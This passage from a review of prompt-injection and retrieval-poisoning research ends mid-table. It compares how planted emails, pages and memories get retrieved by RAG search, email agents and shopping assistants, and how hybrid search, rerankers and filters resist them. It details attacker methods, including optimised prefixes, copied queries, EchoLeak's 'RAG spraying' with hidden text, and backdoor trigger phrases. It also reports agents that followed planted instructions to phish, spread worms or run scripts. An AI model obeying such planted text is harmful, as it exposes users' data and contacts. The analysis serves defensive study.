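Chang and colleagues report that five to ten tokens brought the retrieval rate close to 100% on seven collections (the top seven rows). Only NFCorpus and SciFact reached that level with five tokens, and most of the others needed ten. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, prefixes of around 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80%, and sometimes above 90%. In the paper's summary, they claim near-100% retrieval across all 11 benchmarks, which somewhat overstates the results at the default length of ten tokens. The average at that length was 94.1%, and the rate on MS MARCO varied between repetitions with a standard deviation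 of 13.6 points.

Many systems keep fewer than five passages, so the exact rank also matters. The researchers scored each planted text as one divided by its rank, or 0 if it missed the top five. With ten tokens, the average score was 0.78, so the text usually came first or second. On ArguAna the average was 0.40, so an assistant that kept only the top result would have read the planted text much less often than 77.5% of the time.

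On FiQA, Chang and colleagues optimised a separate prefix for each of eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. The attack succeeded for every query on seven of the models and for 90% of queries on OpenAI's. These rates come in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests that they may rest on as few as ten queries per model. They are good evidence that newer and larger models remain vulnerable, but are too coarse to rank the models by vulnerability.

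Getting the text into the top five did not always change the answer. On HotpotQA, where the ten-token prefix worked for every query, a dozen open models gave the attacker's fixed answer in 10% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. Chang and colleagues conclude that nearly any model can be hijacked once the text is retrieved, and their results support this if it means that the attack works some of the time.

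### Corpus size and competition

One might expect a planted text to get lost in a large enough corpus, but size did not predict the results. The attack reached 99.8% on FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, and 100% on SciDocs, with about 26,000. The two hardest collections were MS MARCO, the largest of all, and ArguAna, one of the smallest. (Chang and colleagues list about 87,000 documents for ArguAna, but Zhong and colleagues and Li and colleagues both count around 8,700.)

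Corpus size matters so little because planted text only has to rank above the fifth-best clean passage to reach the top five. If the office manager's company adds a million payroll documents to the index, the best passages about the warehouse lease stay the same, but adding ten detailed letters about the lease could push the planted email out of the top five. A larger corpus may contain more on any given subject, so size can still matter indirectly.

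On MS MARCO, the fifth clean passage's similarity to the query averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The attacker can't read the corpus to find this threshold, so they make the planted text as similar to the query as possible.

The pattern fits how top-k search works, but it comes from comparing different queries. The queries with strong competition from clean passages may also have been harder to match for some other reason. A firmer test would keep the query and planted text the same and add or remove relevant clean passages.

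The threshold also falls when a system keeps more passages, since the 20th-best clean passage can't score higher than the fifth-best. Zhong and colleagues' top-20 rates are therefore more favourable to the attacker than top-5 rates would have been, and aren't directly comparable with Chang and colleagues' rates.

### What the attack costs and requires

Chang and colleagues paid $0.21 to optimise a prefix for one query with OpenAI's smaller embedding model or one from Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's service, the most expensive they tried. These prices would deter very few attackers. Each prefix required up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. For three open models running on a single high-end graphics processor, the optimisation took between 1.6 and 7.6 minutes.

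The $0.21 price is for one known query. Covering 100 possible questions would cost an attacker $21 and require planting 100 texts, which somebody might notice. Zhong and colleagues' passages took longer to build, but each one covered a whole group of queries. Li and colleagues measured four hours of processor time per passage, so 500 such passages would take 2,000 hours, or 125 hours with the faster method.

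Chang and colleagues optimised each prefix for one query and tested it on that same query, so their rates of nearly 100% apply to an attacker who knows the wording of the search. Zhong and colleagues tested on unseen queries, but needed the model's parameters and, for most models, many planted passages. Neither experiment measured how often one planted email would be retrieved for a question that the attacker had to guess. Chang and colleagues came closer in separate tests with reworded queries and with an email agent that wrote its own searches.

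The attacker also needs access to the target system's embedding model. That is easy if the system uses a public model or a commercial service and the attacker knows which one. Otherwise the attacker has to optimise against a substitute, and Chang and colleagues found that prefixes optimised for one model were often less effective on another.

The BEIR experiment covered only embedding search, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the attack against hybrid search or rerankers. Zhong and colleagues tested their passages on BM25, the keyword formula. Fifty passages that had succeeded against Contriever on 99.4% of Natural Questions queries succeeded against BM25 on none. They also optimised passages for BM25 itself, but these merely repeated a single common word, such as "what", 50 times, and failed completely.

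## How closely planted text must match the search query

The near-100% retrieval rates in the BEIR tests came from text that Chang and colleagues had optimised for the exact query they then ran. An attacker who emails a stranger's AI assistant has to guess the subject and wording of the stranger's question, and may not know how the assistant will rewrite the question or which embedding model scores the match.

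Guessing the query's wording wrong usually lowers the retrieval rate only slightly, but optimising the planted text for the wrong embedding model can eliminate most of it. There is little experimental evidence on how often an outsider would guess the right subject.

### What an email agent searches for

Chang and colleagues tested an email agent on messages from Enron, an American energy company whose staff emails became public after it collapsed in 2001. They chose one employee's mailbox and had the model Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions the employee might often ask, all about energy-trading paperwork, such as how to confirm a deal with a broker. They planted one email for each question.

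The agent could search the mailbox, send emails, look up contacts and run Python code. Each request put one of the ten questions inside a task, such as drafting an email about it. The attacker knew the question but optimised the planted text without the rest of the request.

The agent often searched for something other than the user's question. Chang and colleagues published logs for one of the ten questions, "How many deal discrepancies occur daily and what are the most common types?"

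| Task | What the agent searched for |
|---|---|
| Give a short answer | deal discrepancies report |
| Draft and send an email | deal discrepancies |
| Answer using the emails | deal discrepancies daily report |
| Summarise the relevant email | the full question, unchanged |
| Summarise it, with a team of agents | deal discrepancies daily occurrences common types |

Chang and colleagues treat this rewriting as an obstacle for the attacker, but it may also help the attacker. People could ask about discrepancies in dozens of ways, but the agent reduced the question to a few keywords, which are easier to guess than a whole sentence. The logs cover only one question, so they are weak evidence for either view.

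### How often the search returned the planted email

The researchers compared several ways to make the planted text match the query, including copying the user's question in front of the instructions, adding an optimised ten-token prefix, and doing both.

Copying the question was enough to get the planted email retrieved reliably in most tasks. The email reached the top five every time when the attacker wanted the agent to give a fixed answer, send a mass email to the user's contacts, or run a script. In the worm task, however, the planted email told the agent to add a phishing link and a copy of the planted text to its outgoing message, so that the attack would spread. This email reached the top five only 56% of the time with GPT-4o as the agent's model, and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. With the optimised prefix, the planted email was retrieved 98% to 100% of the time in every task.

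The similarity scores suggest that a small difference can decide whether an email is retrieved. With the question in front, the worm email had an average similarity of 0.70 to the query. The email in the code-running task scored 0.73, and the search always returned it. The optimised prefix raised the worm email's score to 0.77, and its retrieval rate rose to 100%. A search that returns only the top five results would produce this kind of jump. The comparison between tasks is rough, because the agent may have searched for different words in each.

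Length doesn't explain the prefix's advantage. It had ten tokens, while the copied questions had between 11 and 20.

### From retrieval to a successful attack

Chang and colleagues also ran a condition in which they assumed retrieval and put only the instruction part of the planted text in the context. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) in this condition with the rates from the full process, over all runs.

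| Attacker's goal | Model | Retrieval assumed | Question in front | Optimised prefix | Prefix and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 2% | 16% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Phishing link in the agent's email | GPT-4o | 77% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 51% | 64% | 74% |
| Planted text copied into that email | GPT-4o | 1% | 8% | 0% | 18% |
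| | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 46% | 46% | 64% |
| Email to all the user's contacts | GPT-4o | 100% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 64% | 58% | 84% |
| Running a script, one agent | GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| Running a script, team of agents | GPT-4o | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 56% | 42% | 36% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was higher in some rows and lower in others when the researchers assumed retrieval than when they ran the full process. Failed retrieval explains part of the difference. For the phishing link, GPT-4o's ASR fell from 77% when the researchers assumed retrieval to 38% when the attacker relied on the copied question. The search returned that email 56% of the time, which alone would lower the ASR to about 43% (56% of 77%), so most of the fall came from runs in which GPT-4o never received the instructions.

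Retrieval can't explain the rows where the attack succeeded more often in the full process than when retrieval was assumed. GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's script in 4% of runs when retrieval was assumed and in 26% of full-process runs with the optimised prefix. When retrieval is assumed, the model sees the planted text in every run, so in the full process it must have complied more often once it saw the text.

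One likely reason is that the prefix or copied question stays in the email after the search, which changes the text the model reads. A question in front of the instructions might make them look like an answer to it, though it could equally distract the model from them.

Chang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to act on planted instructions when the text is more similar to the query, but their results don't consistently support this. For a team of agents using GPT-4o-mini, the combined version had a higher similarity than the prefix alone (0.83 against 0.78) but a lower attack success rate (36% against 42%). This gap is small relative to the variation between repetitions, and other rows show the opposite pattern. Pasting the complete email, including the prefix, into the context would have separated the effect of the added text from the effect of retrieval.

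In other cases the agent received the planted text but didn't do what the attacker wanted. The search returned the fixed-answer email almost every time, yet the attack success rate never exceeded 16%. In one logged run, the agent reported finding a relevant email with instructions to disregard other documents, then told the user that it couldn't give any figures, so the user got neither the attacker's answer nor a useful one.

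GPT-4o rarely ran the script when it worked alone, but did so in 56% to 80% of runs as part of a team. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the script trusted it because it came from a teammate. That agent never saw the planted email or the user's request. The researchers also adapted the planted instructions for the team, so using a team may not explain the whole difference.

These results come from ten questions about one mailbox. The researchers repeated each experiment five times, and the standard deviation reached 23 percentage points in one condition. Both models date from 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current models. The retrieval rates may apply better to newer models, because they depend on the search and its wording rather than on whether the model resists instructions, though a newer agent might write different searches or run more of them.

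### Reworded questions

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of query wording separately on the BEIR collections. They optimised a prefix for each original question, then searched with five model-written paraphrases of the question instead.

After paraphrasing, the retrieval rate fell by less than ten percentage points in most collections and stayed above 90% in eight. For TREC-COVID, the collection of COVID-19 research, it fell to around 44%, about half the rate in the main test. The researchers also describe a larger drop for MS MARCO, but their figures for it are 69.8% before paraphrasing and 67.9% after.

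The attacker could recover these losses by optimising the prefix for the average embedding of several paraphrases. When the researchers tested such prefixes on paraphrases the attacker hadn't seen, retrieval on MS MARCO rose to 79.1%, higher than without any rewording.

Embedding search is meant to tolerate rewording, but the rewording in this test was also mild. In the published example, someone asks whether they can open an American bank account from home and whether they will have to pay tax on the money. The paraphrase keeps both questions and most of the words. An attacker who has prepared for "When does the warehouse lease end?" should therefore expect to match "What is the end date of the warehouse lease?" The experiment gives no rate for "Can we move out in March?", which is a different question but may need the same document.

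### An unknown embedding model

Chang and colleagues measured how well a prefix built with one embedding model works when another model runs the search. They tested every pairing of eight models on FiQA, the collection of financial questions.

They report that prefixes built on OpenAI's model worked well against other models, with an average retrieval rate of 74%. That average includes OpenAI's own model, and without it the rate is 71%. At the low end, they report 10% for prefixes built on Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model and used against OpenAI's, but their chart shows 30% for that pair and 10% for the largest Qwen3 model. The chart also shows that prefixes built on Contriever-ms failed completely against OpenAI's model.

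Averaging the chart by the model that runs the search brings out a stronger pattern:

| Embedding model running the search | Prefix built on the same model | Average for prefixes built on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 100% | 81% |
| Alibaba's commercial Qwen model | 100% | 81% |
| Voyage AI | 100% | 50% |
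| GTE | 100% | 46% |
| Contriever-ms | 100% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 20% |

The target's choice of model mattered more than the attacker's. The averages range from 20% to 91% depending on which model runs the search, but only from 56% to 71% depending on which model the attacker used.

Prefixes transferred well within the Qwen family, as Chang and colleagues emphasise, but prefixes from outside the family also reached the top five 81% of the time when a Qwen model ran the search. Prefixes from Qwen models reached the top five 36% of the time when other models ran it. These rates, too, may rest on only about ten queries per pair, so small differences mean little. The gap between OpenAI's model and the Qwen models is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

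OpenAI's model was also sensitive to the prefix's position. A prefix built for the start of a text had a retrieval rate of 80%, but this fell to nearly zero when the researchers moved it to position 20. For most of the other models, the rate stayed above 50% wherever the prefix was placed. A mail system that adds a sender, date and subject line before computing an embedding would also move the prefix away from the start. But this isn't a dependable defence, because a prefix optimised for the end of the text still succeeded 60% of the time with OpenAI's model.

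An attacker who doesn't know the embedding model may do better with ordinary language, as long as it is about the same subject as the query. A sentence about warehouse leases should be close to a question about warehouse leases in any competent model, and the copied questions in the Enron test needed no optimisation.

### One question or many subjects

An attacker can write for one question or try to cover many. The exposure rate of a planted email depends on how often people ask about each subject and how often the search then returns the email:

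**exposure rate = sum over subjects of (share of questions on the subject × retrieval rate for those questions)**

Suppose the office manager asks her assistant 1,000 questions in a year. Five are about the warehouse lease, and there are ten on each of 20 personnel subjects, such as holidays and expenses. An email written for the lease question, with a retrieval rate of 95%, would enter the context about five times. An email covering all 20 personnel subjects, with a rate of only 30%, would enter it 60 times. Even at 3% it would do so six times. (All these numbers are invented.)

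The broad email is better for an attacker who wants to steal whatever is in the context, but it doesn't help one who wants to change the answer to a particular question, such as which bank account receives the rent.

The EchoLeak attack used the broad approach. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Security, the company that found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft. The attacker sent one email to an employee and waited for the employee to ask Copilot about something ordinary. The email contained instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address. If Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions, the employee's browser automatically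 loaded the address, which sent the information to the attacker.

According to Ravia, researching the victim and writing for the questions they are likely to ask gives a "relatively poor retrieval rate", because an email with one embedding is close to only a few possible questions. The alternative, which the company calls RAG spraying, spreads the planted text over many subjects. An attacker can do this by sending many emails, or one email long enough for the software to split it into many chunks.

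Aim Security chose the long email and considered filling it with slightly altered copies of the same text, because changing a few characters can shift an embedding while a language model still understands the words. In a test on an OpenAI embedding model, such changes lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as low as 0.7. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't work out which alterations would spread the copies' embeddings well.

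The email used plain language and was divided into sections, each presented as a guide to a different personnel subject, such as onboarding new staff or taking leave. Every section repeated the planted instructions, so a chunk with text matching the search query was likely to contain them too.

Ravia reports that this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't give a retrieval rate or say how many questions the team tried. The embedding explanation is also partly a guess, since the team didn't know whether Copilot used embedding search. EchoLeak shows that a real product could retrieve a broad email, but not how often this would happen.

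A recipient might be suspicious of an email with a dozen guides to office procedures. Attackers can avoid suspicion by hiding the text. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Microsoft's search indexes hidden text in an email's body or attachments, which makes it available to Copilot.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that customers were unaffected and didn't need to do anything.

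Breadth doesn't help if the text is too general. An earlier email worm used company introductions, from sources such as Wikipedia, as the text meant to match queries. Chang and colleagues found that this text had a retrieval rate of effectively zero in their setting. A general description of a company may be loosely related to many questions without being closer to any of them than the genuine emails are. The EchoLeak email was broad as a whole, but each section was about one subject.

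### Special phrases and stored memories

An attacker doesn't need to guess the question if the query is certain to contain a phrase chosen in advance. In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, researchers planted records in an agent's memory or knowledge base and optimised a phrase to make the agent retrieve them whenever a query contained it.

Chang and colleagues object that attacks of this kind don't show whether a natural question would retrieve the planted text. The attacks also require access to the retrieval model's internals. An email's sender can rarely make the recipient type an odd phrase, so the attacks make more sense for someone who controls part of the query, perhaps through a prompt template that other people copy. They belong to older research on backdoors, in which a system behaves normally until a secret signal appears.

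Attackers can also exploit an assistant's memory to avoid guessing the search query. Some assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. If planted text causes an assistant to save a false memory, the original page or email no longer has to match any query.

Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one company, and the finance chief signs a contract worth millions. Weeks earlier, the finance chief had clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and this had manipulated the assistant.

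In a case like this, the user's click brings the planted text to the assistant, so the text doesn't have to be retrieved by a search. The saved memory may still have to match a later question, but that is easier to arrange, because a memory that favours one cloud supplier is relevant to almost any question about choosing a supplier, however the finance chief words it. If the assistant loads all its memories into every conversation, no match is needed.

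The difficulty moves to getting the memory saved, which rarely happened when Pulipaka and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Questions an attacker can predict

Chang and colleagues had access to the mailbox when they wrote their ten questions, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. One question asks how to correct errors in EnPower, a system name that few outsiders would think to include. Another asks how to handle missing deals that brokers report, and a broker who traded with Enron might well have expected that question. How well an attacker can predict a question depends on what they already know about the victim's work.

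Employees in almost every large organisation ask how to claim expenses, book leave or set up a new colleague's account. These are probably the easiest questions for an outsider to guess, and EchoLeak's sections covered subjects like these.

Frequently asked questions may also have the most competition from the company's own documents. A company that often gets asked about parental leave has probably written about it, and those documents should match the question well. But if the company has only one good page on the topic and the system keeps five passages, the other four places may go to much weaker matches.

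An attacker could also invent the subject that the user asks about. If the office manager receives an email about a parking dispute at the warehouse, she may ask her assistant what the dispute is about. No genuine message mentions the invented dispute, so the planted email should easily rank first. The attack requires the manager to notice the email and ask about it, but not to trust it. Neither the Enron test nor the EchoLeak account covers this case.

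The office manager's question about the lease is somewhere in between. A stranger would have little reason to think of it, but her landlord knows when the lease ends and can expect her to ask about it in the months before. An attacker using the landlord's compromised account could email her about the lease in ordinary language, and wouldn't need an optimised prefix or any knowledge of the embedding model.

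## What hybrid search, rerankers and filters keep out

Many products add keyword scoring, reranking and filters to the kind of embedding search that Chang and colleagues attacked. These stages stop most text optimised only for embedding similarity. They are much less effective against text that contains the query's words and reads like an answer, and attackers can write such text more easily.

### Keyword search against optimised text

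Thornton tested hybrid search on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site about computer security. In each of 50 attacks, Thornton planted two documents. One contained harmful instructions, such as how to switch off a login check, and the other was mostly ordinary text that linked those instructions to harmless subjects. Thornton used a gradient-guided search to reword both so that their embeddings moved closer to the target query's embedding.

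With embedding search alone, both planted documents reached the top five in 19 of the 50 attacks (38%). When Thornton gave keyword scores 30%, 50% or 70% of the total weight, no attack got both documents into the top five. The optimisation had raised the planted documents' similarity to the query without adding enough of its words, so genuine documents that contained those words ranked higher.

That zero is the number of attacks in which both documents were retrieved, but an indirect prompt injection usually needs only one planted text in the context. With embedding search, at least one of the two documents reached the top five in 36 of the 50 attacks (72%). Thornton gives no such figure for hybrid search, so some of the harmful documents may still have been retrieved without the other document in their pair.

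The result also depends on the corpus. Thornton ran 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, and both planted documents reached the top five every time, with embedding search and with all three hybrid settings. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the planted documents also had to stay hidden by appearing for fewer than 30% of harmless queries, and they appeared for more than 90%. This would matter to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but the sender of an email like EchoLeak's would benefit from text that is retrieved for almost every question.

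Weak competition probably explains the difference. A small sample of encyclopaedia articles contains little about bypassing a login, so a planted document can outrank the others even with a poor keyword score. On a security forum, many genuine posts use the same words.

Thornton also tested attacks designed for hybrid search. Adding keywords to the planted documents failed in all 25 combinations of keyword density and search weights. When the documents were optimised for both similarity and keyword overlap, the search returned both of them in all 25 trials at each weight. Thornton counts only 20% to 44% of these trials as successes, depending on the weight, because many of the documents also appeared for harmless queries. By the same measure, the original attack on embedding search succeeded 6% of the time. The 38% figure for that attack counts retrieval alone.

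By either measure, the joint attack did better against hybrid search than the simpler attack did against embedding search. But Thornton ran the joint attack on only 2,000 documents, under 3% of the forum corpus, so the planted text competed with far fewer genuine documents.

In a separate test, Thornton skipped the search and put the planted pair directly into the contexts of five models. An automatic check found harmful instructions in 47% of GPT-5.3's answers, the lowest share, and 93% of Llama 4's, the highest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the check flagged 60% of answers, but a model acting as judge marked only 7% of answers as safety violations. The automatic check may therefore have counted answers that mentioned the planted content without giving usable instructions.

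### Pages that contain the query's words

An attacker can get keyword overlap without any optimisation. Zhou and colleagues used 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 test queries, and built four kinds of planted page for each query. They ranked the pages with BM25, latent semantic analysis (an older technique that infers similarity of meaning from which words occur together), and a hybrid that averaged the two scores. The table shows how often the planted page reached the top ten.

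| Planted page | BM25 | Hybrid | Latent semantic analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the query's main terms in its title and opening | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Opens with a summary written for the query | 100% | 98.7% | 84.7% |
| Copies most of a relevant abstract | 76.3% | 68.0% | 59.0% |
| Puts the query's terms in hidden fields that the search indexes | 100% | 99.7% | 96.0% |
| All four kinds | 94.1% | 91.6% | 84.5% |

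Thornton's hybrid search blocked every pair on the security forum, while Zhou and colleagues' let through more than nine pages in ten. Hybrid search penalises text that lacks the query's words, so planted text that contains them can still rank well. Thornton's optimised documents did well in only one of the two rankings that hybrid search combines, but Zhou and colleagues' pages did well in both. Thornton's joint attack fits this explanation, because its success rate rose from 20% to 44% as the search gave keywords more weight.

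The 92% rate may be too high for a modern hybrid system. Zhou and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the genuine abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. BM25 scored 0.66, latent semantic analysis 0.30 and the hybrid 0.46, so the hybrid did worse than BM25 alone. A learned embedding model would probably find the genuine abstracts more reliably, making it harder for planted pages to rank highly. The attacker also knew every query, and it is easier to get a page into the top ten than the top five.

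In Chang and colleagues' Enron test, a learned embedding model usually ranked planted emails containing a copied question in the top five. These emails would probably rank high in a keyword search too, because the agent's searches reused words from the question.

### Chunking and reranking

Zou and colleagues' attack put the target question in front of a false passage, so a keyword search should also retrieve that passage. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in a system that split documents into chunks and reranked them, and designed a new attack for the whole pipeline. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) over all queries, with GPT-4o writing the answers.

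| Corpus | Zou and colleagues' attack, embedding search only | The same attack, with chunking and reranking | New attack, with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88.2% | 13.3% | 92.2% |
| HotpotQA | 87.6% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
| MS MARCO | 85.3% | 15.3% | 89.2% |

Nie and colleagues did not separately report how often planted text reached the model. But the same model wrote the answers in both systems, so most of the drop probably occurred because planted text didn't reach the model or arrived in pieces.

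The paper attributes the drop to chunking, which can separate the text that matches the query from the false answer, and to reranking, which favors passages that answer the query on their own. But the chunks in these tests were unusually small, at 128 to 512 characters (roughly 30 to 130 tokens), compared with OpenAI's default of 800 tokens. At 128 characters, the best chunk of a planted document kept a median of 32% of the whole document's similarity to the query. At 512 characters, it kept about 71%. A system with 800-token chunks would often leave a short planted passage whole, so these results probably overstate how much chunking protects in practice.

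The new attack shows that an attacker who plans for chunking and reranking can recover almost all of the lost success. In its main version, the attacker had open models similar to the target's reranker, so the result doesn't apply to someone who knows nothing about the system. The exact figures also need some caution, because removing one component of the attack lowers its success by 19 points according to the paper's text but by 49 according to its table.

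### Product pages at each stage

Yin and colleagues recorded where attacks failed in their tests of shopping assistants. They tested BM25 and an embedding model separately, with 200 product searches each. For each search, they took the product ranked tenth after reranking and edited its page with each of seven attacks. Retrieval returned ten products, the reranker kept five, and the assistant recommended three. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, did both the reranking and the recommending.

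The table averages the results for the two search methods. For the last column, Yin and colleagues assumed the edited page had been retrieved and placed it directly among the reranker's ten candidates.

| Text added to the product page | Survived the first search | Reached the assistant | Recommended | Recommended, retrieval assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text that overrides the model's instructions | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
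| Model-written review | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| Model-written reasons to choose the product | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| Model-written text refined by trial and error | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Optimised tokens (average of three attacks) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

The first search left out about two-fifths of the pages containing the override text because that text diluted the product description with unrelated words. The model-written reasons did slightly better in the full system than when retrieval was assumed. They tended to repeat the customer's query, which raised the page's rank in the first search.

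Yin and colleagues say that attacks using optimised tokens mostly stop working in a realistic pipeline, but even when retrieval was assumed, these attacks got the assistant to recommend the product only 2% of the time.

The assistant recommended three of the five products it read, so a product picked at random from those five would be recommended 60% of the time. Pages with the override text did not do much better, succeeding in 72% of the cases where they reached the assistant. How often the pages reached the assistant explains much of the difference between the attacks.

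The first search protected the assistant mainly from pages that had ranked poorly to begin with. When the researchers edited the product in sixth place, 89% of the pages got through the first search, and the average success rate was 33% both in the full system and with retrieval assumed. For products in tenth place, the average was 30% with retrieval assumed and 23% in the full system.

All these products already ranked in the top ten before the attack, so the survival rates measure how much an edit damages a page's existing ranking. They don't predict whether a search would return a newly planted email.

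### Rerankers that follow planted instructions

The rerankers in Nie and colleagues' tests only score how relevant a passage is. Some systems instead use a general language model to rank the candidates. This model reads the planted text before the assistant does, and the text can cause it to rank the page higher.

Yin and colleagues measured the effect of reranking by giving an assistant the same ten candidate products with and without it. Reranking raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points when all ten products still went to the assistant. The gain was 25.5 points for the override text and the three kinds of model-written text, which moved the edited product from tenth place to around third on average. Passing only the top five products to the assistant reduced the average gain by 4.6 points.

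The order of the candidates also changed the result. The reranker favoured edited pages near the end of its input, while the assistant favoured those near the beginning. Moving a page with the override text from sixth to tenth place in the input raised its chance of reaching the reranker's top three by about 35 percentage points.

When the test assumed retrieval and put the page with the override text in tenth place, where this reranker was easiest to influence, the page reached the assistant 69% of the time. In the full system, the first search missed two-fifths of the pages, which alone should have cut the rate to about 41%, but the actual rate was 21%. Position may explain part of the difference, because some of the retrieved pages may have appeared earlier in the list, where the override text had less effect.

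The researchers chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable, so a more resistant model might promote the pages less. But a developer who adds a language-model reranker adds a second model that can follow instructions in planted text, and when it does, the exposure rate rises.

### Filtering suspicious pages

A filter can remove a page that has already ranked well. Zhou and colleagues designed one that gives each candidate a risk score before the system builds the context:

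**risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)**

Here r is the page's relevance to the query, a measures signs of search manipulation such as repeated terms, and i measures how much the text resembles an instruction. The products ar and ir let a and i count differently on highly relevant pages. The weights come from training examples, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

The system withholds any page whose risk is above a threshold, and lower-ranked pages move up until the model has ten. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would remove at most 0.5% of clean results in a calibration set.

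Quarantine cut the exposure rate from 94.1% to 15.8% with BM25, from 91.6% to 15.1% with the hybrid, and from 84.5% to 13.8% with latent semantic analysis. It removed 0.59% to 0.65% of clean results on the test queries, slightly more than intended, and lowered ranking quality by at most 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Screening only for search manipulation reduced exposure about as much but lowered ranking quality by 0.11. Screening only for instructions left exposure at 42%.

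Instructions phrased as questions were the hardest to catch. With the hybrid search, half the pages with question-like requests about sentiment still reached the top ten results after quarantine. An attacker could choose such requests because they look much like ordinary text.

No attacker in the study adapted to the filter, and the test pages were the same four kinds that Zhou and colleagues used in training. Nobody can rerun the experiment exactly, because the original records are unavailable. In the follow-up with 104 cases, quarantine removed the planted instructions from 83 contexts. The researchers confirmed no hijack even without the filter, so the follow-up can't show that the filter would have prevented one.

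Other filters look only at the text. Yin and colleagues tested one of these, Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta model trained to detect injections. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 96% on the override text but close to zero on all three kinds of model-written text, which the first search had retrieved most often.

The researchers then trained the model on attacked pages from 104 of their own product searches, and its average F1 rose to about 97% on a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean pages. When one page in ten was attacked, about 29% of the pages it flagged were harmless. The training and test sets used the same seven attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the model would recognise a new one.

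Thornton tried flagging documents that appeared mostly for sensitive queries. This method scored an F1 of 0.63 on Wikipedia articles but only 0.17 on the security forum. It would also tend to miss a broad planted email, because such an email appears for ordinary questions about leave and expenses.

### Testing whether a match is fragile

If a planted text ranks well only because of a few optimised tokens, disturbing those tokens should lower its score sharply. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defences based on this idea, and *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) proposes a third. This Yin is not the one who tested shopping assistants.

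RAGPart splits each document into N fragments and computes an embedding for each. It averages the embeddings of every possible group of k fragments, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. With five fragments in groups of three, there are ten groups. If the attacker's matching text is in two fragments, nine groups contain at least one of those fragments, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging dilutes a single planted fragment too much for the document to be retrieved, so at most three of the ten searches retrieve it.

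If three fragments contain matching text, seven groups include at least two of those fragments, and the planted document can win the vote. The guarantee therefore fails against a document that stays on the query's subject throughout.

RAGMask takes the top results of an ordinary search, hides one short stretch of a document at a time, and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch causes a large drop in similarity, RAGMask removes that stretch. It then ranks the cleaned documents again.

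Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on Natural Questions and FiQA with four embedding models and four kinds of attack. Both reduced the share of queries that returned a planted document. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask did less harm to the retrieval of relevant documents.

Their costs grow in different ways. In floating-point operations per query, the researchers estimate them as

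**RAGPart: 2 × n × D × C(N, k)**

**RAGMask: R × (l / m) × c**

where n is the number of entries in an embedding, D is the number of documents and C(N, k) is the number of groups. R is the cost of computing one embedding, l is the document's length, m is the length of the hidden stretch and c is the number of candidates. For a million documents, 512-entry embeddings and ten groups, RAGPart needs about 10 billion operations. If RAGMask checks 20 documents of 500 tokens, ten tokens at a time, it has to compute 1,000 embeddings. At a billion operations each, that is 100 times RAGPart's cost. But RAGMask's cost stays the same as the corpus grows, and RAGPart's doesn't.

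ProGRank runs the embedding model 20 times for each passage, hiding random tokens and switching off random parts of the model. In each run, it calculates how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the model's parameters. If the responses vary a lot between runs, ProGRank lowers the passage's score, with the largest penalties for passages near the top of the ranking.

Yin, Qi and Cheng tested it and three earlier defences, GRADA, GMTP and RAGuard, against three attacks on three datasets. The table gives the average ASR, as judged by a language model, the time per query, and the quality of answers on HotpotQA without an attack.

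| Defence | ASR | Seconds per query | Answer quality without an attack (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | | 0.44 |
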